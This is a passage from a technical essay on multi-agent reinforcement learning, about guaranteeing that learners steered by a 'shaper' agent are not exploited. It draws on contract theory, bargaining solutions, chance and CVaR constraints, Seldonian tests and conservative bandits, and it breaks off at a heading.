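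The learner's position is similar in some ways. Its contribution matters, since mutual cooperation needs both players, but it gets a poor share because it has no model of the shaper's aims and can't hold out for more. A learner held exactly at its baseline is worse off than the ship's owner in one respect, because it gains nothing while the owner gains a tenth of the cargo.

The main counterargument is that the shaper could permissibly have stayed away. If it is acceptable to leave the learner alone with a payoff of 1, it seems odd to object to an interaction that also leaves it at 1 and benefits someone else. A demanding rule could backfire if the shaper's operator decided not to take part because of it, since the learner would then lose any gain it might have had. Also, if the learner is a simple program, any complaint about fairness presumably belongs to its owner.

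The shaper's freedom not to play is a less convincing defence once the designer has decided that the two will play, because the remaining choice is how to divide what they produce. The shaper's best policy under the floor also wastes much of the possible gain. Compared with mutual cooperation, the shaper gets 0.66 more per round and the learner gets 2 less.

One remedy is to guarantee the learner a share of the gain. Let $G_S$ and $G_L$ be the amounts by which the shaper and the learner exceed their baselines, and let $\kappa$ be the learner's minimum share. The constraint becomes

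$$G_L\ge\kappa\,(G_S+G_L)$$

Both sides are sums of expected payoffs, so the same algorithm works with a slightly different combined reward, $(1-\lambda\kappa)\,r_S+\lambda(1-\kappa)\,r_L$. The table shows the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma example.

| Learner's guaranteed share of the gain | Share of trials with exploitation | Shaper | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (floor only) | 69% | 3.66 | 1.00 |
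| A quarter | 41% | 3.40 | 1.80 |
| Half | 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A quarter share lowers the shaper's payoff by about 0.26 per round and gives the learner 0.80. Even at a half share, the shaper earns three times what it would have earned as an ordinary learner, so its operator still has a good reason to take part. But the designer now needs a baseline for the shaper too, and the operator can claim a larger share of the total by overstating that baseline.

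Bargaining theory offers a way to divide the gain without choosing a percentage. The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome that maximises the product $G_S\times G_L$. At the floor this product is zero, because the learner's gain is zero. At mutual cooperation it is $2\times2=4$, the highest value available in the example. Maximising the product is equivalent, at each step, to training on

$$r_S+\frac{G_S}{G_L}\,r_L$$

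as long as both gains are positive. The weight on the learner's payoff rises when the shaper is getting more of the gain and falls when the learner is. Unlike a fixed sum, it therefore also guards against the outcome in which the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. But the weight becomes very unstable when the learner's gain is close to zero, which is where an exploitative shaper starts. A practical approach would be to train with the ordinary floor until both players are safely above their baselines, then switch to the bargaining objective while keeping the floor in place.

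## Keeping the floor as the interaction unfolds

Even if a shaper finishes training with a plan that meets the floor, it can leave the learner below the floor by changing the plan partway through the trial. This is a particular risk under an onward floor, which applies at every moment to the payoffs still to come. The shaper may let the learner fall behind in one episode if it will make up the difference later, so what it can do in the current episode depends on what it has committed to do in later ones.

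### How re-planning breaks a promise

Suppose a trial has three episodes, and in each the shaper chooses the learner's payoff $u$ at a cost to itself of $u^2$, so each extra point costs more than the last. The learner's baseline is 1 in the first and last episodes. In the second, it is 3 if other partners want to play with the learner (the busy case) and 1 if they don't (the quiet case). The two cases are equally likely, and just before the second episode the shaper finds out which one it faces.

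The onward floor is then $1+2+1=4$ at the start. Before the second episode it is 4 in the busy case and 2 in the quiet case, and before the last episode it is 1.

| Shaper's plan | Episode 1 | Episodes 2 and 3, busy | Episodes 2 and 3, quiet | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the baseline | 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 7 |
| Cheapest plan under the onward floor | 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 6 |
| Cheapest plan, recalculated before every episode | 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 4.5 |

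In the busy case, the plan that is best for the shaper gives the learner 2 in the second episode, a point below its baseline, and makes up the point in the third. But if the shaper recalculates before the third episode, it counts only that episode, whose baseline is 1, so it provides 1. The learner finishes with 4 instead of its baseline of 5, even though each plan met the onward floor when the shaper made it.

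The learner should get 2 in the third episode after a busy second episode and 1 after a quiet one, even though the third episode looks the same either way. A policy that responds only to current conditions cannot make this distinction. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2009) explains the general problem. Dynamic programming normally uses the Bellman equation to find the best action from the current state alone, but when a constraint depends on future actions, that equation no longer holds and the whole history can matter. Economists have two ways to condense that history into one extra number.

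### Promised payoff

One way to maintain the floor is to track the payoff the shaper still owes the learner. *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (Spear and Srivastava, 1987) uses the agent's expected future utility as a state variable, which reduces a many-period contract to a single-period problem. *Dynamic Contracts* (Koeppl, 2014) applies the same idea to an agent who can leave at any time.

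For a shaper, let $x$ be the ordinary state before episode $n$, $w$ the payoff it owes the learner from then on, and $B_n(x)$ the baseline for the same episodes. The most the shaper can earn is

$$V_n(w,x)=\max_{a,\,w'}\Big\{r_S(x,a)+\mathbb E\big[V_{n+1}(w'(x'),x')\big]\Big\}$$

subject to

$$r_L(x,a)+\mathbb E[w'(x')]\ge w,\qquad w'(x')\ge B_{n+1}(x')\ \text{ for every } x'$$

Here $a$ is the shaper's behaviour in the episode, $r_S$ and $r_L$ are the shaper's and learner's expected payoffs from it, and $w'(x')$ is the promise for each possible next state $x'$. The left-hand condition makes the shaper keep its existing promise, through payoffs now or promises for later. The right-hand condition stops it from promising less than the floor. The trial starts with $w=B_1(x)$.

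The three-episode example can be solved backwards:

1. In the last episode, a shaper that owes $w$ provides it at a cost of $w^2$.
2. In the second episode, the cheapest way to provide $w$ is to split it equally between the two remaining episodes, at a cost of $w^2/2$. This comes to 8 when the shaper owes 4 and 2 when it owes 2.
3. At the start, the shaper owes 4. It must promise 4 for the busy case and 2 for the quiet one, which is 3 on average, so it provides 1 immediately. The expected cost is $1+(8+2)/2=6$.

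Before the last episode, the stored promise is 2 after a busy second episode and 1 after a quiet one. The recalculating shaper lacked this information.

*Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) studies a similar problem between a firm and a worker. The worker dislikes swings in income, and the firm can smooth them, but either side can leave for the open market. A contract is *self-enforcing* if neither side ever has a reason to break it. In the best such contract, each market condition has its own range of acceptable wages. The wage stays the same while it is inside the current range and otherwise moves by the smallest amount that brings it back inside.

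*Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007) proves that the best contract cuts the wage only when the firm would otherwise want to quit. Suppose a contract cuts the wage tomorrow although the firm has no wish to quit. The firm could pay slightly less today and slightly more tomorrow, leaving the worker equally satisfied. Because the worker values a steady income, this change costs the firm less, and the higher wage tomorrow makes the worker less likely to leave, so the original contract wasn't the best one. In the shaping example, the learner's payoff likewise rises from 1 to 2 in the busy case and stays there.

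If only the worker can leave, the wage should reflect the best job market since the worker was hired. Thomas and Worrall report considerable evidence for this in wage data. If the firm can leave too, the worst market should also matter. Macis found that it did in Italian manufacturing, but evidence from the United States and Britain is weaker.

### A weight that accumulates

The other way to condense the history is to record how much the floor has constrained the shaper so far. Marcet and Marimon do this by giving the weaker party a weight in the stronger one's objective and carrying it forward:

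$$M_n=M_{n-1}+\alpha_n,\qquad \alpha_n\ge 0$$

The increase $\alpha_n$ is zero unless the floor binds before episode $n$. From that episode on, each point of the learner's payoff counts as $M_n$ points of the shaper's own. This weight changes during a trial and never falls, unlike the ordinary training multiplier, which changes between updates and can decrease.

In the example, the shaper chooses $u$ to maximise $M_n u-u^2$, which gives $u=M_n/2$. The floor at the start sets the weight at 2, so the learner gets 1. In the busy case the floor binds again, the weight rises to 4, and the learner gets 2 in both remaining episodes. In the quiet case the weight stays at 2. This is the same plan as before.

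A shaper that re-plans from scratch effectively resets the weight to zero. Before the last episode, the floor raises the weight only to 2, so the learner gets a payoff of 1. If the shaper keeps the accumulated weight of 4, it can re-plan any number of times and still choose a payoff of 2 for the learner. The designer therefore doesn't have to ban re-planning, as long as the shaper keeps the weight when it re-plans.

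This equivalence can fail when the problem isn't convex, roughly when a mixture of two plans can do better than any single plan. Shen, Kübler and Zhou (2025), in *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments*, give an example with an agent who likes risk. The principal can pay between 0 and 1 in each of two periods, the agent values a payment $c$ at $c^2$, and the total value has to reach 0.8. If both periods count equally, the cheapest fixed payment is $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.89$. A lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.8 costs 0.8 on average. The multiplier method finds this lower cost, which no fixed payment can match. The lottery leaves the agent with nothing one time in five, because it meets the constraint only in expectation.

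The Prisoner's Dilemma shaper that exploits the learner in 69% of trials is a lottery of the same kind. Shen and colleagues distinguish constraints that apply before the current lottery draw from those that apply after it. An onward floor should apply after the draw, counting it as part of the history. If the draw selects exploitation, the learner can expect only 0.10 per round, so the floor rules out that mixture but still allows cooperation.

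Marimon and Werner (2021) extend the accumulating-weight method to cases where one weight fits several payoffs, as can happen with linear preferences. The Prisoner's Dilemma example is one such case. Its weight of about 0.33 doesn't determine how much the shaper owes the learner, so a designer would have to store the promised payoff as well.

### Giving the number to a trained policy

To use promised payoffs, the designer feeds $w$ to the shaper's network along with its usual observations. The network outputs its behaviour for the episode and a promise for each outside condition that might follow. The training program raises any promise below the floor, stores the promise for the condition that occurs, and feeds it to the network in the next episode.

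The saving depends on making different promises for different conditions. A simple ledger that subtracts what the learner has received, and raises the balance to the floor when necessary, can lose that saving. In the example, after the learner receives 1, the ledger carries a debt of 3 into the quiet case, where 2 would be enough. Even if the shaper adjusts its first payment, its expected cost with the ledger is 7.2, more than the cost of matching the baseline.

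The weight needs only one input. Let $W_L(x,m)$ be the learner's predicted payoff over the rest of the trial if the shaper starts from state $x$ with weight $m$. Before each episode, the program sets

$$M_n=\max\big\{M_{n-1},\;\min\{m: W_L(x,m)\ge B_n(x)\}\big\}$$

The designer trains the policy across a wide range of weights so that it can respond to a new weight without retraining. This is probably the easier method for a neural network, but it depends on an accurate forecast of the learner's payoff and on that payoff changing smoothly with the weight.

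When the shaper can't see the learner's parameters, it may also need to estimate them. *Contracting over persistent information* (2020) uses the promised payoff and a belief about the hidden state as the two state variables in a related problem.

### Private baselines, withheld pay and weak promises

So far the shaper has known the learner's baseline. In standard contract models, every type of agent has the same outside option, so the principal typically has to ensure participation only for the type that gains least from the contract, at one end of the range. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, lets the outside option depend on the agent's private type. The types that gain nothing, or that the principal excludes, may then be in the middle of the range.

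The same can happen with learners. Suppose slow, average and fast learners earn 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 with the shaper and would earn 1.0, 1.7 and 1.8 without it. A designer who tested only the slow and fast learners would see both gain 0.2 and miss the average learner's loss of 0.1. Asking learners' owners for their baselines creates another difficulty, which *Filling Positions Without Transfers* (2026) analyses for job applicants. An applicant can misreport their outside option and then refuse the resulting offer if it is unattractive, so a rule that prevents either move alone may not prevent the two together.

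The onward floor is also much weaker if the shaper can hold something that belongs to the learner. *Dynamic Reward Design* (Liu, 2026) describes a firm that takes a $100 deposit from a worker and returns it if the worker comes in the next day. Coming in costs the worker between $0 and $10, and the firm pays $5. A worker whose cost turns out to be $10 still comes in, because losing $5 is better than losing $100. The onward floor holds easily at that point, since the worker gets $95 by continuing and nothing by leaving.

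Contracts often forbid charges like this, but withholding pay can have the same effect. In one of Liu's examples, work is worth 2 to the firm on each of three days, and the worker's daily cost is random between 1 and 2. If the firm pays 1.5 for each day worked, it earns an average of 0.75 over the three days. The firm's best scheme pays only at the end, and only if the worker never stops after starting. The worker then gets 4.82 for all three days, 2.76 for the last two or 1.14 for the last one. This raises the firm's expected payoff to 1.01, while the worker's, calculated from the same figures, falls from 0.375 to about 0.34.

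A worker with a cost of 1.70 on the first day would start. If the cost is then 2 on both remaining days, the worker loses 0.88 overall. Continuing on the last day is still worthwhile, since it brings in 4.82 at a cost of 2, but only because leaving would forfeit the pay for the first two days. The designer can close this gap by counting everything the learner has already earned as part of what it would keep if it left.

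A promise also works only if the shaper can be held to it. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2020) studies a principal who can commit to today's terms but not to tomorrow's, and adds the constraint that the principal must want to carry out each later step when it arrives. Under this constraint, a promise of 2 in the last episode of the three-episode example is worth only 1, because the shaper will provide no more than the floor. To meet the floor in the busy case, it then has to provide 3 in the second episode, which brings its expected cost back to 7. The shaper's operator therefore has its own reason to want a binding commitment, such as letting a third party store the accumulated weight.

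If an agent reveals how little it would accept now, the principal may make it a worse offer later. Doval and Skreta therefore make the principal's updated belief part of the mechanism's design. A designer could similarly limit what the shaper remembers about a learner's outside options, though the shaper would then adapt somewhat less well.

### Payments and contracts in reinforcement learning

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) combines contracts with sequential decisions. At each step, the principal offers a non-negative payment for every possible outcome, and the agent sees the offer before it acts. The paper's algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best policy for the current contracts and finding the principal's best contracts for that policy. In a game of $T$ steps, the algorithm reaches a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* in at most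 $T+1$ rounds. In such an equilibrium, each side's policy is a best reply from every state onwards, so the principal never relies on a promise it would later want to break.

Under this arrangement, a single agent earns at least as much from any policy with the payments as without them, because payments are never negative. An agent that responds optimally from every state therefore does at least as well as it would have done unpaid. This guarantee fails if the agent makes mistakes. Ivanov and colleagues offer extra payments to correct deviations from the principal's preferred policy, but these are meant to protect the principal's plan, not the agent's payoff.

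They also trained a principal to raise total welfare in Coin Game with as little payment as possible, then tested it on agents whose training it didn't control. A simpler, hand-written payment rule with the same subsidy achieved much lower welfare. But with two agents, nonnegative payments no longer guarantee each agent's payoff floor, because paying one can change how it treats the other.

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) assume much less about the agents. A mediator watches no-regret learners and pays them to settle on an equilibrium it has chosen. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every length of trial, but that the average payment per round can shrink to zero. In Stag Hunt, for example, a mediator could pay 1.1 to a player who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag is then the better choice whatever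 the other player does, and once both hunt stag, the mediator pays nothing.

The guaranteed bounds on the average payment and the distance from the target shrink slowly. In games where players move once and simultaneously, the bounds shrink as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. In games with several stages, where the mediator sees only the moves that players make, the bounds shrink as $T^{-1/8}$, so halving them takes 256 times as many rounds. The largest payment the mediator may make in one round also has to grow in these multi-stage games.

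Steering works whether or not the target is good for a particular learner. In Chicken, the mediator could choose the equilibrium in which the learner swerves and earns 1, half its ordinary-learner baseline. The payments can't make up the difference because the average payment goes to zero.

Vanishing payments may not be enough if the target isn't an equilibrium. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) prove that some targets require a constant payment in every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defecting always earns one extra point, so the mediator would have to pay each player more than 1 per round for as long as it wanted both to cooperate.

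Contracts between the players can avoid that expense. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an agent proposes rules for transferring rewards, and any agent can veto them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players might agree that a lone defector pays the cooperator 1.5. A lone defector would then earn 2.5 instead of 4 and the cooperator 1.5 instead of 0, so each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both gain by accepting the contract, because they each earn 3 instead of 1. A veto is the closest thing in this literature to a participation constraint, but it protects only an agent that can tell whether the contract is good for it.

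### What continued play does not prove

Contract theory can often treat participation as evidence of benefit because its agents predict what a contract will bring them and leave if they can do better. The learner in ShapeLLM could not make that prediction and had no move for leaving, so its continued play of the Prisoner's Dilemma, at a payoff of 0.10 per round, was not evidence that it benefited.

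Even a worker who foresees everything may stay in a bad job. Thomas and Worrall write the worker's participation constraint as

$$V\ge\chi-C$$

where $V$ is the value of staying, $\chi$ the value of the outside option and $C$ the cost of quitting. The higher the cost, the less the firm has to offer. If leaving is impossible, $C$ is effectively infinite and staying is compatible with any payoff at all. A floor for learners should therefore use $\chi$ without subtracting $C$.

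Mistaken beliefs create the same problem. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal and the agent have different models of how the environment responds to actions. Suppose an agent accepts 0.5 per success for work that costs it 0.3 per attempt, because it expects to succeed 90% of the time and gain an average of 0.15 per attempt. If the true success rate is 50%, it loses an average of 0.05 per attempt, although it accepted willingly.

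The results above therefore carry over to learners to different degrees.

| Result | Required of the weaker side | For a learner that only updates from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Promised payoff and accumulating weight | Nothing, if the state includes how it learns | Both still work as records of what the shaper owes, but someone has to enforce them |
| Smallest-change wage rule (Thomas and Worrall) | Values future pay when deciding today | May no longer be the best plan, because the timing of pay changes what it learns |
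| Pay withheld to the end (Liu) | Works now for pay later | Fails if it judges each round only by that round's payoff |
| Steering with vanishing payments (Zhang and colleagues) | Low regret | Holds, but doesn't guarantee the floor |
| Nonnegative payments leave a single agent no worse off | Responds optimally from every state | Holds on average in the long run for a no-regret learner that faces the same choice each round |
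| Later terms must suit the principal (Doval and Skreta) | Anticipates those terms | The principal is still tempted, and the learner takes no precautions |

The two-phase contract shows how much weaker the long-run version of the nonnegative-payment result is. The learner averaged about 0, no less than it would have earned by idling, but it worked at a loss for the whole unpaid half. A best-responding agent would have refused to work during that half.

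### What a right to exit would add

*Calibrated Mechanism Design* uses an example to show the value of leaving. A seller knows whether demand is high or low, but the buyer knows only that the two are equally likely. When demand is low, the good is worth 2/3 to the buyer on average, and the seller gives it away. When demand is high, it is worth 5/6 on average, and the seller charges 1.5. Before the first round, the buyer therefore expects to break even. If demand is high, the buyer loses 2/3 once, realises that the price will stay the same and leaves, whereas a buyer who couldn't leave would lose about 67 over 100 rounds.

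A no-regret learner can get much of this protection without foresight if it can sit out any round for a payoff of $b$ that the shaper can't affect. Its average payoff is then at least $b$ minus its regret per round. In Chicken, a sit-out payoff of 2 would raise the learner's long-run minimum from 1 to 2, the ordinary-learner baseline. No learning algorithm could guarantee that much within the original game. Someone would have to provide the sit-out payoff.

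The regret guarantee also takes a long time to become useful. With three moves and payoffs that span 8 points, the bound for exponential weights allows a shortfall of about 1.7 per round over 100 rounds. It takes about 28,000 rounds for the bound to fall to 0.1. If leaving is permanent, the guarantee doesn't apply in this form, because the learner can't try leaving, compare the results and come back.

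For learners with no such guarantee, the designer can make the decision for them. A monitor could end the trial once the learner's running total is more than 1 point below its baseline. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a baseline of 1, the learner can fall at most 1 point further behind each round, so it would finish no more than 2 points behind. This limit holds for any learning method and any plan the shaper has. But the monitor would sometimes end harmless trials after bad luck, and it would also end trials in which later gains would have made up for early losses.

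A learner's right to exit can also change the shaper's behaviour before the learner uses it. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) finds that, in a standard model of delegation, a principal gives an agent more discretion when the agent's outside options improve. Similarly, a shaper that loses all future income when its learner leaves has a reason to keep the learner's payoff up, provided that the shaper's training included trials that ended with the learner leaving.

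Leaving doesn't undo what the learner has learned. The exit payoff therefore has to account for the time the learner needs to relearn its old policy, unless it has a saved copy to return to.

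## Turning a floor on average into one for each learner

The Prisoner's Dilemma shaper that exploits 69% of its learners still meets its floor of 1 per round exactly, because the floor applies to the average payoff. The exploited learners earn 0.10 per round and the other 31% earn 3. To protect each learner, the designer has to identify what the guarantee averages over and replace the average with a stricter requirement where it matters.

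### What a guarantee can average over

In that example, the shaper chooses at random at the start of each trial. Every learner has the same odds and an expected payoff of 1 before the draw. But an unlucky learner loses 0.90 per round for the whole trial.

The average can also be taken across different learners. If 69% of learners are trusting and the shaper can recognise them, it can exploit all of them and cooperate with everyone else. The average payoff is still 1, but a trusting learner now has no chance of a good outcome. A test that records only the average would give the same result for this shaper as for the random one.

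A third kind of average is over the policies saved during training, as in the mixtures Lu and colleagues warn about. Suppose 69% of the saved policies exploit. If the designer draws one policy and uses it for every learner, there is a 69% chance that every learner ends at 0.10. The guarantee then holds only on average over all the draws the designer could have made.

Errors in the baseline don't cancel for the learners affected either. If a designer's estimates are right on average, roughly half of the floors will be too low. All the learners under one of those floors share the same shortfall, and another project's floor being too high doesn't help them.

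Finally, a guarantee about the finished shaper doesn't cover the learners it trained on. In the multiplier example, the shaper exploited learners until the fourth update. If it had trained on 100 real learners per update, 400 would have ended at 0.10 before it first cooperated. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, try to keep every policy during training within its constraints. Their method changes the ordinary gradient step as little as needed to satisfy the estimated constraints, with a margin that grows with the size of the step. They also calculate how many episodes of data are enough for an update to a safe policy to produce another safe policy with a chosen probability.

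That probability applies to each update separately. If each of 1,000 updates has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. "Safe" here also refers to an expected total, so a policy that exploits 69% of learners could count as safe throughout.

### A separate floor for each kind of learner

If the designer can tell kinds of learner apart before the trial, each kind $k$ can have its own floor:

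$$\mathbb E[U_L\mid k]\;\ge\;U_L^0(k)\quad\text{for every } k$$

Training then needs a separate multiplier for each kind. Suppose half the learners are trusting and half are wary. Exploiting a trusting learner earns the shaper 3.96 per round, and exploiting a wary one earns it 3.40. The exploited learner gets 0.10 in either case, and cooperation still gives both players 3.

With a single floor of 1 on the average payoff across all learners, the shaper does best by exploiting all the trusting learners and about 38% of the wary ones. Trusting learners then average 0.10, wary learners average 1.90, and the shaper earns 3.56 per round. With a separate floor for each kind, the shaper exploits 69% of each, both kinds average 1, and it earns 3.47, only 0.09 less. But most learners of both kinds still end at 0.10, because each floor applies only to the average within a kind.

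If there are too many kinds to list, a neural network can supply the multipliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, developed such a network for problems like driving, where every state has to be safe. They explain that a single multiplier tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. A network of multipliers has its own difficulty, since raising the penalty in one state also raises it in similar states, which makes the usual swings worse. Their remedy adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect before the multiplier has caught up. They also train the network to match a calculated target,

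$$\max\{\lambda(x)+\rho F(x),\,0\}$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the current multiplier in state $x$, $F(x)$ measures the violation there and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. For a shaper, $x$ could describe the learner at the start of the trial and $F(x)$ could be its expected shortfall.

Each kind of learner also needs its own baseline. With 20 kinds and 95% confidence in each estimate, the chance that at least one estimate is wrong can be as high as 64%, even if the errors are independent. Requiring 99.75% confidence for each kind brings the overall risk back to 5% and takes about 1.8 times as many runs per kind. Kinds that the designer hasn't thought of get no protection.

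### Limiting how often and how badly learners lose

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a breach. If $X$ is one learner's actual average payoff over the trial and $b$ is the floor per round, the constraint is

$$\Pr(X<b)\le\delta$$

With $\delta=10\%$, the Prisoner's Dilemma shaper can exploit at most one learner in ten. It will probably exploit that many, since it earns 3.96 by exploiting a learner and only 3 by cooperating.

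Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, show this effect in a controller that makes a single choice. Doing nothing has zero cost and always fails, while trying has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the rule requires success 25% of the time, the lowest-cost policy tries only half the time, although always trying would double the success rate. They propose counting only the costs of successful runs, so that failing on purpose no longer lowers the total. In simulations of a delivery robot that had to arrive safely 60% of the time, this lowered the average cost of successful trips from 21.8 to 19.7.

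The equivalent for a shaper is to give it no credit for what it earns from a learner that finishes below the floor. The shaper then scores 0 for exploitation and 3 for cooperation. In games with negative payoffs, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma scored in years of prison, a score of 0 would be a reward, so the designer has to score a breach as worse than any ordinary outcome.

A chance constraint treats a learner at 0.99 and a learner at 0 as equally serious breaches. The designer can take the size of the loss into account by putting a floor under the average payoff of the worst-off share $q$ of learners. This average is known as *conditional value at risk*:

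$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(X)=\max_c\Big\{c-\tfrac1q\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,c-X)\big]\Big\}\ge b$$

The best $c$ is the payoff that separates the worst-off share from everyone else. In the example, if the shaper exploits a share $x<q$ of learners, the worst-off group averages $3-2.9x/q$. Keeping that average at 1 or more requires $x\le 0.69q$, so a floor for the worst-off tenth allows the shaper to exploit at most 6.9% of learners.

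| Guarantee | Learners exploited | Shaper | Average learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average learner gets at least 1 | 69% | 3.66 | 1.00 |
| At most 10% of learners get less than 1 | 10% | 3.10 | 2.71 |
| The worst-off tenth average at least 1 | 6.9% | 3.07 | 2.80 |
| Every learner gets at least 1 | 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Full protection reduces the shaper's payoff by 0.66 per round. In a game with more chance, the reduction could be much larger, and training would need many more trials because only the worst-off learners provide information about their group.

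Both constraints compare an individual's payoff with a baseline that is itself an average, and this can condemn a harmless shaper. Half of the unshaped learners in ShapeLLM's Chicken finish near 1, below their baseline of 2. A rule that at most 10% of learners may finish below 2 would therefore fail an ordinary opponent. It makes more sense to compare the two distributions and require that

$$\Pr(X_{\text{shaped}}<b)\le\Pr(X_{\text{unshaped}}<b)+\delta$$

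at several values of $b$. ShapeLLM's shaper would still fail, because nearly all of its learners finish close to 1.

### High-confidence tests before deployment

Even a well-chosen constraint may fail because the designer trained on too little data. Philip Thomas and co-authors developed *Seldonian algorithms*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, to limit this risk. If $A(D)$ is the shaper that a training procedure $A$ produces from data $D$, the requirement is

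$$\Pr\big(U_L(A(D))\ge U_L^0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The designer trains a candidate on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If a lower confidence bound on the learner's payoff in the test is above the floor, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, which counts as meeting the requirement, and the designer can use the default player instead.

With Hoeffding's inequality, the test for a known floor $b$ is

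$$\bar X-h\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\;\ge\; b$$

where $\bar X$ is the average payoff of $n$ test learners and $h$ is the range of payoffs. For 1,000 learners, payoffs from 0 to 4 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.155. A shaper that leaves its learners with exactly 1 on average will almost always fail. One that exploits 60% of its learners gives them an average of 1.26 and will almost always pass. High confidence in an average is still only a statement about an average, so a designer who cares about the breach rate has to test the breach rate.

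The test learners also have to come from the same population as the learners the shaper will meet, and the designer can't keep trying new candidates on them until one passes. If ten unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Related methods use records of an existing policy to find a better one, but *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) notes that this works only if the records cover enough different behaviour. The designer can learn little about how learners respond to shaping from records of unshaped learners, and so would need trials with a shaper.

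### A running account for each learner

A designer can also enforce the floor during the trial, by letting the shaper risk only what its learner has already gained. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) studied this idea with the example of a company that wants to try new versions of its website without its revenue ever falling more than 10% below the usual level. A *bandit* problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown average rewards. Wu and colleagues make one option the default and require that, after every round, the total reward is at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the default would have earned.

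The company in their example risks its own money, whereas a shaper risks the learner's. But the arithmetic is the same. If the learner's baseline is $B$ per round and its payoff is never below 0, the shaper may take a risk in round $t$ only if

$$\sum_{s<t} r_L^s\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,t\,B$$

The right-hand side already includes round $t$, so the learner stays above the limit even if it gets nothing in that round.

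For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with $B=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the learner gets 3 or 4 when the shaper cooperates and 0 or 1 when it defects. The shaper may therefore defect only if the learner is at least 1 point ahead of its baseline. The table shows a shaper that defects whenever the rule allows it.

| Round | Learner's surplus before | Shaper | Learner | Learner's payoff | Surplus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
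| 1 | 0 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | Cooperates | Defects | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | Defects | Defects | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 1 |

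The learner finishes with 11 points against a baseline of 10 and never falls behind that baseline, while the shaper finishes with 31. Against a learner that always cooperated, the shaper could repeat a cycle of one cooperative round and two exploitative ones and average 3.67, about as much as it earns by exploiting 69% of learners outright. In this game, the account gives every learner the floor while barely reducing the shaper's payoff. It works whatever algorithm the learner uses, but it doesn't make the shaper share the gains or undo the habits the learner keeps afterward.

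The account must also be able to grow. If the shaper's only safe option were to play like an ordinary learner, which gives its partner 1 per round, the surplus would stay at 0 and the shaper could never take a risk. Wu and colleagues avoid this by allowing slack. With $\alpha=0.1$, each ordinary round adds 0.1 to the account, and the shaper can take its first risk in round 10. If the learner gets nothing in that round, it ends the round with 9 points in total instead of 10.

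Their main algorithm, Conservative UCB, handles unknown rewards by trying the most promising option only if a low estimate of the total reward stays above the limit. Otherwise, it plays the default. The extra reward it gives up to stay above the limit grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha B)$, so halving the slack roughly doubles this loss. They prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a loss of about this size, even if the limit applies only at the end. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that in practice a similar algorithm often plays the default for a very long time before it starts to explore.

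If the default's reward is also unknown, Conservative UCB estimates it as it runs and uses the high end of the estimate for rounds when it didn't play the default. The company can do this because its usual website performs the same whenever the company goes back to it, which isn't true of a learner that the shaper has already changed.

These methods also differ in what they constrain. Conservative UCB's guarantee covers expected rewards and holds with high probability. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards actually received, as the table above does. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each round's expected reward to reach a fixed share of the baseline, without keeping a running total across rounds.

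Garcelon and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning, where each action also changes the situation for the next one. They explain that a floor on actual rewards generally can't be kept without slack, because even the best policy can do badly by chance. The slack has to grow with the square root of the number of rounds. If chance moves the learner's payoff by about 1 point in each round, independently, it typically moves the total by about 10 points over 100 rounds. Their algorithm therefore compares the expected rewards of the policies it has run with the expected reward of the baseline policy, so it doesn't protect the learner from bad luck.

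They also warn that returning to the baseline policy may not rebuild the account. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner that the shaper has taught to cooperate would keep falling behind at first. If relearning can take five rounds and the baseline policy is the shaper's only fallback, the shaper should keep 5 points in reserve on top of the point it is about to risk.

### Paying learners back

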